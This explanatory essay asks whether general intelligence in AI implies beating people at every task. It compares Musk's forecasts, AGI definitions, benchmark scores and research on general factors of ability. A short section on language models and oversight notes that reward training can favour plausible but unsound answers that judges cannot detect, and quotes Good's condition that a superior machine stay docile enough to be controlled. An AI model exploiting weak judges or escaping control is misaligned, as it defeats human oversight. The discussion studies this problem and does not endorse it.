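# Does general intelligence in AI imply superiority in every human ability?

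## What does it mean to say AI will surpass people in every way?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things people use their minds for, such as playing chess or translating a letter. Machines have been better than people at some of these tasks for decades, and some forecasters expect them to become better at all of them. This expectation often rests on general intelligence, the ability to perform or learn a wide range of tasks, though researchers disagree about how wide the range and how good the performance must be. But being able to do many tasks does not imply doing each of them better than people. A family doctor, for example, treats a wider range of illnesses than a heart surgeon but is not better at heart surgery.

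Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, made a sweeping version of the forecast in August 2019, when he debated Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to the transcript in Boreham and Ding's *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, Musk said that people still beat computers only in a "smaller and smaller corner of intellectual pursuits" and that "soon we will be far, far surpassed in every single way". He called this guaranteed, unless civilization ended first.

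Other reports differ slightly. TechNode (2019) has a single "far". Novet (2019), writing for CNBC, leaves out "soon" and ends the quotation with "I guarantee it". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2019) has neither "soon" nor "far". All three include "in every single way". The edited extracts in Caixin Global's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) omit the sentence but keep a milder one, in which Musk expects AI to be "much smarter than the smartest human". That is a different forecast, since one person can be smarter than another overall and still lose to them at chess.

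In the transcript, Musk had just been talking about intellectual pursuits, so he probably did not mean running or carpentry. He has since limited the claim explicitly, though it still covers every digital task. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), quotes an August 2026 post in which Musk predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will outdo people at "anything digital", by which he means any task that does not involve "shaping atoms".

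Ma denied that AI would surpass people. He told Musk that computers may be clever, but people are much smarter. By his definitions, cleverness comes from knowledge and smartness from experience. He also argued that people can never create anything smarter than themselves. That argument is weak as it stands, because Ma granted that computers remember better, calculate faster and play better chess than the people who built them. Later in the talk he argued, more defensibly, that machines do better wherever there is order and logic, and people do better where there is none, as when someone falls in love for no reason.

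Musk's evidence came from games. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the program AlphaGo later beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, by four games to one. Musk ranked such problems by their "degrees of freedom", roughly the number of ways a situation can unfold. Checkers has few, chess has many more, Go has more still, and reality has the most. The progression from chess to Go supports his remark that the human corner is shrinking, but it doesn't show that the corner will vanish, since a quantity can shrink every year and never reach zero. The victories also came from separate programs, and Deep Blue could not play Go, so they don't show that one system can win everywhere.

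### Even, uneven and partial leads

Suppose an AI system and a group of people attempt the same set of tasks. The system's scores on each task make up its capability profile, and the people serve as the human baseline. The system has dominance over the baseline if it scores higher on every task. Dominance is an even lead if the margins are similar across tasks, and an uneven lead if they vary widely. A system has a partial lead if it scores higher than the baseline on some tasks and lower on others.

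Invented scores out of 100 show how these come apart:

| Task | Human baseline | Even lead | Uneven lead | Partial lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving mathematics problems | 60 | 80 | 98 | 99 |
| Writing software | 60 | 80 | 95 | 97 |
| Reading diagrams | 60 | 80 | 66 | 79 |
| Negotiating | 60 | 80 | 61 | 45 |
| *Average* | *60* | *80* | *80* | *80* |

All three systems have the same average, so the average can't distinguish them. Ma's description of machines fits the system with the partial lead, while Musk's "in every single way" fits only the other two. A one-point lead at negotiating would satisfy the wording that CGTN printed, but would hardly satisfy the "far, far" in the transcript. Even so, "far" only sets a minimum, and the lead could still be uneven. A system that led by 20 points at negotiating and by 35 at mathematics would be far ahead of people at both.

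Dominance in this sense means outperforming people, whether or not AI controls them. Ma conflated performance with control in Shanghai, where he also said it was impossible that machines would ever control people. By 2025 he was describing human control of AI as something to secure, as Luz Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba’s Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans*.

We can tell who is ahead at a task more reliably than we can tell by how much. Twenty points in mathematics and twenty points in negotiating have no common unit, and leads that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another. For example, going from 98 to 99 out of 100 adds only one point but halves the number of errors. Changing the scale doesn't change who is ahead, as long as the new scale ranks performances in the same order.

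Whether a system leads on every task also depends on how finely someone divides up the tasks. If reading diagrams and negotiating are merged into a single entry, "office work", the system with the partial lead averages 62 on it, against 60 for the people. It then leads on every entry in the shorter list, although the system itself has not changed. A forecast about "every" task is therefore hard to assess until the forecaster lists the tasks.

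People can already do some tasks as well as anything could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gives the example of tic-tac-toe in *Superintelligent* (2016), where a machine can play perfectly but can't beat a person who also plays perfectly. He therefore counts a machine as superintelligent if, in each cognitive domain, it either beats all humans by a significant margin or performs so well that improvement is impossible. No machine could surpass people "in every single way" if the phrase is read literally. A sensible version of the claim makes an exception for tasks that people already do as well as possible.

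### Better than whom?

Suppose the 60s in the table are an average adult's scores, and the best experts score 97 at mathematics, 90 at software, 95 at reading diagrams and 85 at negotiating. The system with the uneven lead beats these experts at mathematics and software but loses to them at the other two tasks, so it has an uneven lead over average adults and only a partial lead over experts. The system that scores 80 on every task is well ahead of the average adult on all four but behind the experts on all four.

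The best expert in each field is a demanding baseline because it combines the strengths of many people. Suppose an AI system scores 90 at each of four tasks, while every specialist scores 95 at one task and 50 at the rest. The system has a higher average than any person, but at each task somebody beats it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said he thought AI might be "smarter than any human" by the end of the year and would be no later than 2027 (NDTV, 2026). That forecast could come true if the phrase means having a higher average than any one person, yet fail if it means beating the best person at every task.

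At Davos Musk also said that AI would be smarter than "all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031. In July he told *The Economist* that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years, according to *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026).

Humanity as a whole is harder to surpass than any individual, partly because people have built tools and institutions that help them think. In an essay on the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts notepads and spreadsheets among the aids that raise a person's effective intelligence, and scientific journals, anonymous peer review and the patent system among the institutions that raise collective intelligence. A mathematician with a library, a computer and critical colleagues will solve problems that she couldn't solve in an exam room. If the tools include AI, the comparison is between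 AI working alone and people working with AI.

In April 2024, in remarks that Marcus reprints, Musk expected the total "sentient compute" of AI to exceed that of all humans within five years. This compares total quantities, and more computing does not by itself make AI better at any particular task. In the same remarks, Musk expected AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025. Marcus judges that this prediction failed, and treats the August 2026 post about digital work as the same prediction with a new date. His complaint about slipping dates is fair, but the two predictions differ, because a machine could be smarter than any one person on some overall measure and still do some digital tasks badly.

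### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's superintelligence

The idea is much older than Musk's version of it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in organism.earth's online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Such a machine would have to beat the best person in every intellectual activity by a wide margin, though the margin could vary from one activity to another.

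Good then argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument requires superiority in only one of the many activities his definition covers. A machine that far surpassed people at designing machines but was worse than them at writing novels could set off the same process.

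Bostrom's definitions are looser. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the phrase "virtually all domains of interest". Both wordings permit exceptions, so a machine that outperformed the best experts in 98 fields out of 100 and trailed them in two would presumably qualify. The Edge essay uses "every significant cognitive domain", which still leaves someone to decide which domains are significant.

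Bostrom also argues that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though they can do things no individual can. They are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Humanity's institutions therefore surpass an individual only in some abilities, and a machine could be better at conversation than the scientific community but still worse than a person who is good at it.

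A definition can't settle whether a machine with general intelligence would come to surpass people in every way, because that is a question of fact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, expects systems with human-level generality to lead quickly to AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities". As evidence, it says that once people have found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally come to do it far better and faster than people, and that AI spent little or no time at the level of the top professionals in board games and protein structure prediction. This record is good evidence that machines seldom stop at the human level once they become competent at a task, but weaker evidence that they become competent at every task, because it leaves out the tasks that nobody has managed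 to automate.

### Language models, benchmarks and oversight

Arguments about general intelligence in machines are now mostly about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The program chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to write whole answers, including working software. Many models also accept images and can operate other programs.

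Developers train a model to predict text instead of writing out its rules by hand. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and train it on an enormous quantity of text, changing the numbers little by little so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. The score is the logarithm of that probability, a choice that *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces to theory much older than ChatGPT. With natural logarithms, a model scores about −0.7 if it gave the true word a probability of one half, about −4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred, and 0, the maximum, if it was certain of it. Confident mistakes therefore lower the score sharply, and in the long run a model does best by giving each word the probability with which it actually occurs.

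The next stage is training by reward, or reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or responding to a request for advice, and a human judge or an automatic checker rates the attempts. The training procedure then makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a trained model can do. If people have taken the same test, their scores serve as a human baseline. A benchmark may cover one skill or average many into a single score, and a model that beats the baseline has outperformed only the people who were tested, on the tasks in that benchmark.

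Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Oversight means checking what a system does, correcting it and, where needed, stopping it. Alignment depends on oversight partly because, in training by reward, a judge who cannot tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one will reward both.

Oversight also consists of tasks, such as reading the system's work, noticing a false statement in it, or judging whether a plan is dangerous. If the system has a partial lead, people may still be better at some of these tasks. If its lead is uneven, people are worse at all of them, perhaps slightly worse at one and far worse at another. If its lead is even, the gap is not especially small at any task. Good saw that superiority raised a problem of control. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, on the condition that it is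 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it" under control. People would then be relying on a machine far more capable than they are for the means to oversee it. The version of Good's text on organism.earth omits this condition, but an extract on the e-book service Bookmate includes it.

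## Does the definition of general intelligence require being better at everything?

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models could attempt almost any task described in words, though they did many of them badly. Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* uses this contrast to show that a system's level of intelligence is a separate dimension from its generality.

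Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying that many people now use "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, to mean superintelligence. In the same month, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" without naming a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Huang's claim implies that AI has overtaken people at everything only if the definition he had in mind requires it. A definition doesn't require this if a system could satisfy it and still be worse than people at some task.

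### A weighted total over all environments

The most mathematical definition is universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They judge an agent, meaning anything that acts and receives rewards, by its performance in every environment that a computer program could describe. Its score is a weighted total:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about one billionth. Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007)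 that some such weighting is unavoidable because nobody can take an equally weighted average over infinitely many environments.

Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits, and rewards range from 0 to 1. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earns rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 0.69 in total, while an agent that earns 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 scores about 0.56. The first agent is more intelligent by this measure, although it does far worse in the third environment. An agent can therefore have a high total score despite doing badly in some environments, especially those with small weights.

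*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that no agent can dominate another across the full set of environments, where dominating means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every agent is therefore Pareto optimal, even one that repeats the same action forever. This is because, if two agents behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and penalises the second's, and another environment does the reverse. So even AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, does not dominate the agent that repeats one action.

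The environments where AIXI falls short are artificial, each designed only to penalize a particular choice. The theorem does not rule out dominance on a smaller set of tasks, such as those people actually do. Universal intelligence would also be hard to use to check Musk's forecast, because no program can compute K for every environment. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the definition's two major limitations, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the definition as theoretical and unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

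### Learning speed and human thresholds

François Chollet, who is behind the ARC reasoning tests, equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency", taking into account what a system knew beforehand and how much experience it had (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). A system can learn efficiently and still perform poorly. If a machine reaches a certain standard at the piano in ten hours and a person needs a thousand, the machine learns a hundred times as efficiently. But if it stops after ten hours, it will play much worse than a concert pianist.

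ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The word "any" makes this stricter than most definitions, since a system that could never learn to negotiate would fail it. But the system only has to learn as efficiently as a human. A newly built AGI might be worse than experienced people at every skill, and how much it later improved would depend on how much it practised.

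In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to meeting this standard on one test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. About 500 members of the public had played the games to provide a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It had no lead over that player on the other 4%. These results came from a setup that preserved the model's reasoning between moves, where its best score was 99.9%. In the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only its own notes, its best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize still did not call the model AGI, because the games have a narrow scope and fixed rules.

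Other definitions set a threshold for performance. *Levels of AGI*, a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems separately by breadth and by performance. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that the framework placed the leading language models of its time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". No public system had then reached "Competent AGI", the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI. Such a threshold can be well below the best human performance. For example, a system that qualifies by outperforming half of all adults at each task may still be worse than the other half at every task.

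OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If we divided such work into 100 equally valuable kinds, a system could qualify by outperforming humans at 51 of them, even if it did worse at the other 49. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used a broader definition, "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", but a system could meet it without doing those tasks better than people.

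At least one definition in use does require superiority. Aguilera Briones reports that AI experts have been asked in surveys when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Anyone who meant this by AGI would have to accept Musk's "every single way", at least for work, but they would have assumed superiority in the definition rather than derived it from generality.

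### GPT-5's average and its lowest score

The most detailed recent definition comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, which 33 authors published in October of that year. By their definition, an AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading psychological map of human abilities that puts a general factor above the rest. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total. Rescaled so that 100 is full marks for each ability, their scores for two OpenAI models were:

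| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| *Average* | *27* | *57* |

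A system counts as AGI when its average score reaches 100. Since no ability can score more than 100, the system must score 100 on all ten. The full definition therefore requires a system to reach the human standard on every ability tested, but not to exceed it. That standard is one well-educated adult, not the combined skills of the best experts, and because scores are capped, they don't show whether a system exceeds it. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, using Bostrom's definition.

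At overall scores below 100, strengths in some abilities offset weaknesses in others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and nothing for long-term memory storage. Storage is the ability to keep new information from recent experience, such as an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could average 90 and still score 0 on storage, which they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole capability profile.

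Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaced the ordinary average with a family of averages called power means. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, the power mean is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean). At p = 0 it would require dividing by zero, so Fourati uses the value it approaches as p nears 0, which is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, because a large negative power turns small numbers into very large ones and the weakest score outweighs the others. For scores of 0.5 and 1, for example, the power mean at p = −10 is 0.54.

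The three invented systems from the first section, which all had an average of 80 against people who scored 60 on every task, show how much p matters:

| System | Arithmetic (p = 1) | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Minimum (p → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even lead | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Uneven lead | 80 | 78 | 77 | 61 |
| Partial lead | 80 | 76 | 72 | 45 |

The system with the partial lead loses to people at negotiating, yet its harmonic mean is 12 points above theirs. The loss shows up only in the minimum. "Surpassed in every single way" is therefore a claim about a minimum, while most definitions of general intelligence concern an average or a threshold. Strictly, the relevant minimum is the system's smallest margin over people on any task, because people do not usually score the same on every task. A system whose lowest score is 70 still loses on that task if people score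 80 on it.

Fourati reports an arithmetic mean of 58, a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0 for GPT-5. The model's lowest score is 0, for long-term memory storage. The 58 comes from an earlier version of the scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues later revised it to 57.

The true geometric mean is 0, not 16, because any product that includes a zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any score below 0.000001 with 0.000001, which he describes as the least competence a test could detect. This gives the reported 16 if the scores run from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 100 that accompanies his formula, the same constant would give about 10, and a floor of one percentage point would give 39. The result for the same profile therefore depends heavily on how one treats the zero.

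A real improvement in memory would also raise the geometric mean sharply. Fourati simulates raising the storage score from 0 to 30. On the revised profile, this raises the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 60, but it raises the geometric mean from 15 to 54 and the minimum from 0 to 30.

For an overall score, Fourati averages the power means from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. In support, he notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in Chollet's series, and that these results are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the scales have nothing in common except that both run to 100, and an easier test would have favoured 58.

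Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, instead criticises the equal weights, arguing that a slow system can still learn over time but a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Yet Reynolds's illustrative alternative weights reduce memory storage from 10% to 7%, and they would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64. Changing the weights can change the average score but not the minimum.

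How finely someone divides the abilities affects the minimum score, as in the "office work" example. GPT-5's 40 for visual processing combines partial marks for perceiving and generating images with zeros for visual reasoning and for scanning a complex picture. Its 70 for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. When a score is an average of parts, at least one part is no higher than the average, so splitting an ability can lower the minimum but never raise it.

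These scores are dated. In August 2026 the project's website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no later model seems to have a published score on the same scale. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to do better than GPT-5 when it runs inside software that lets it act as an agent, especially on memory. If so, GPT-5.4 may not have the zero that was GPT-5's lowest score.

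### LeCun, Hassabis and whether people are general

In December 2025, two prominent researchers disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

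Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

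Two systems could be equally general in Hassabis's sense even if one beat the other at everything, or if each won at different tasks. An old laptop and a supercomputer can run the same programs if both have unlimited time and memory, but the supercomputer will win any timed contest. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player in history, may be as general as a computer in this sense, yet he loses to it at chess because he has limited time to move.

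LeCun developed his side of the argument in the 2026 paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder and others. They reply that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, its finite memory, time and attention limit people to a "tiny sliver" of all possible problems. Hassabis could accept most of this, since he had already granted that finite systems specialise. Both sides also agree that people can learn a remarkable variety of skills, and they now disagree largely about whether that variety should be called "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only a dispute about words, and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a field.

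LeCun's view that human abilities cover only a small fraction of possible problems does not make AI any less likely to surpass people. If he is right, a machine can beat people at everything they do by mastering that small fraction, without being able to solve every possible problem. This may still be hard, because human abilities include the skills that evolution has been improving for longest.

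### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence and the "no free lunch" theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it learns.

This definition requires only that the system could come to beat people at whichever task it took up, not that it be ahead at all of them at once. A machine that needed a week to become the world's best negotiator, and lost its skill at mathematics in the process, could qualify as an SAI even if it never surpassed people at every task simultaneously. The paper explicitly does not require mastery of all human tasks together. It is less consistent about the range of tasks, since the formal definition covers any task humans can do, while the abstract covers only important ones.

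According to the "no free lunch" theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, all methods of searching for a good solution do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on this theorem in their case for specialisation. They take it to mean that no single general-purpose method works best for every problem, and that a system good at literally everything is therefore not feasible.

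For example, three closed boxes may each contain a prize or be empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Ann and Ben may each open two boxes, and each succeeds by finding at least one prize. Ann always opens boxes 1 and 2, and Ben always opens boxes 1 and 3. Both succeed in six of the eight arrangements, but Ann succeeds and Ben fails when the only prize is in box 2, and the reverse happens when it is in box 3.

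Now suppose that the contents of boxes 1 and 2 always match. Only four arrangements remain: all the boxes are empty, only box 3 has a prize, only boxes 1 and 2 have prizes, or all three do. Ann succeeds in two of these and Ben in three, including both of Ann's. Ben's method hasn't changed, but the arrangements in which Ann beat him can no longer occur.

The tasks people do have patterns that a method can exploit. Sentences follow grammar, for example, and dropped objects fall. Most of the problems in the theorem's average have no such patterns. The theorem rules out a method that is better than the rest on average over all possible problems, but it does not rule out a machine that beats people at everything they do. Under the theorem's equal weighting, that machine would have to do worse than people on some other problems, but these could be patternless puzzles that nobody has any reason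 to solve. The theorem applies equally to human brains, so it does not favor people over machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument, based on limited resources. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, while a specialist can use all of it on one. They also point out that training a system on one task can make it worse at another. So they expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at folding proteins than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts.

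That may well be right, but people do a finite number of things, and they are not protein-folding specialists. To surpass people, a general system has to beat them, not the best machine that engineers could build for each task. These two standards can be very far apart. In chess, for example, the paper describes building a program much stronger than Carlsen as "not particularly difficult". A general AI system could come second to some specialised machine at every task and still be better than every person at all of them. The paper also recommends combining specialists into larger systems where a problem needs it. If such a system sent each task to the best-suited specialist, it could outperform people at everything even though none of its parts did.

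## If abilities rise together, do they reach the same level?

Most definitions of general intelligence do not require a system to be better than people at everything, but a generally intelligent system could still be if its abilities rise together. If machines that improve at mathematics also improve at negotiating, we might expect a machine far ahead of people in mathematics to be ahead of them at negotiating too. Psychologists have studied how human abilities correlate for more than a century, and researchers now apply the same methods to AI models.

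### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which means that the scores correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, while 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Spearman proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or *g*, underlies all the scores. Psychologists call such a variable a general factor.

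One way to measure how much the factor accounts for is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people, and this sum is the first principal component. If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the component's share of the variation is:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first factor explains 10% of the variance in scores across ten unrelated tests, and 46% across ten tests that all correlate at 0.4. In people, it typically explains 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

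People can be much better at one thing than another even when the abilities are correlated. Suppose scores on two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, and someone scores three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average on the first. About one person in 740 does that well. On the second test, we should expect them to score 1.5 standard deviations above average, which about one person in 15 reaches. A brilliant mathematician will probably be a better negotiator than most people, though still worse than many.

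Krakauer separates *g* as a statistic from *g* as a cause. The statistic is well established, and general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. It is much less certain whether one mental capacity produces it. The statistic could also arise because each test draws on many small processes, some of them shared between tests, or because abilities help each other grow during childhood.

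### Does the factor weaken among the most able?

In 1927 Spearman suggested that test scores correlate less strongly among people with higher ability, an idea psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If he was right, a person's result on one test predicts their result on another less accurately for very able people than for others.

Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies published over a hundred years. They found that as ability rises, the average correlation between tests falls, and so do the tests' loadings on *g*, which measure how closely each test follows the general factor. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* illustrates the size of the effect by comparing high and low scorers on verbal reasoning among 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Across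 seven other tests, the first component accounted for 43.6% of the variation among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. It would have accounted for 14% if the seven tests were unrelated, so the general factor was weaker among the high scorers but still substantial.

Critics doubt that the law reflects anything about ability. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, note that only a little over half of the studies in the meta-analysis directly confirmed it. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, showed that lopsided distributions of test scores can imitate it. Their simulated scores followed the law when the distribution had a long tail at the top, and showed the opposite pattern when the long tail was at the bottom. The lopsidedness did not have to be large. Most of the evidence for the law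 comes from methods with this weakness.

*Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) found by simulation that low motivation or illness can also produce the pattern. A child who is ill on test day may do badly on every test, so low scorers' results correlate more strongly than their underlying abilities do.

Newer methods have not settled the dispute. Korneev and colleagues tried one on real test results from military school recruits and on three simulated datasets, only one of which contained a true effect. The method could not clearly tell the true effect from the imitations in the other two. Hartung, Doebler and colleagues (2018), in *Dedifferentiation and differentiation of intelligence in adults across age*, found that years of education made no difference to how strongly on-the-spot reasoning and acquired knowledge correlate, though education is only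 a rough stand-in for ability.

Two recent analyses of German test data support the law. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* covers 42,207 children and adolescents, and finds that loadings fall slightly as ability rises. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) covers 4,129 people who took the Wechsler tests, and supports the law at all ages, with the largest effects in young adults. The effect is probably real but modest, and both studies tested people, so we can't assume that machines follow the law.

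### Ayumu and the numerals

All these correlations compare people with other people. Researchers have to give people and chimpanzees the same mental tasks to find out whether people do better at every one. In 2007, one such comparison seemed to favour a chimpanzee.

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa tested six chimpanzees who had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. Five numerals appeared briefly in random positions before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A random guess would be right once in 120 attempts. The shortest exposure was 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to scan the screen.

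Nine university students did worse when the numerals were shown for less time. So did Ai, the best of the chimpanzee mothers, who scored below the students' average. The accuracy of her young son Ayumu hardly changed. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79% of the time, and none of the students came close to that. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

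But Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) reported that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. In 2010 Cook and Wilson reported that two practised students substantially outperformed him. Two people is a very small sample, but enough to refute the claim that human memory cannot match Ayumu's on this task.

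People also do better on more general tests. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed the evidence in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and estimated that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, compared with about seven for human adults.

Ayumu therefore shows that a more generally intelligent species can be worse at a mental task until it practises, but not that it can be permanently worse. The students' general intelligence gave them no lead at an unfamiliar task, though other people matched or beat Ayumu after practising. The same caution applies when a machine beats people who have never tried a task, because people might do much better with practice.

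### The general factor among AI models

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, and Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, both did this, as did Krakauer, and each analysis found one dominant factor:

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variation |
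|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Principal component analysis | 79.4% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component analysis | 90% |

Each of Zhu's 96 configurations is a model at one setting for how much it reasons, so the same model can appear more than once. Unlike principal component analysis, principal axis factoring tries to exclude variation specific to each test. The first two analyses used scores from the same public leaderboard, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm each other.

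All three shares are higher than the 40–60% typical of people, but this doesn't mean that models' abilities are more closely linked than people's. The samples mix old models with new ones, which are better at nearly everything. Suppose two models from 2023 score 10 and 12 on one benchmark, and 12 and 10 on another. Two models from 2026 score 90 and 92 on the first, and 92 and 90 on the second. Within each year, the correlation between the benchmarks is −1, because the model that is better at one is worse at the other, but across all four models it is 0.999.

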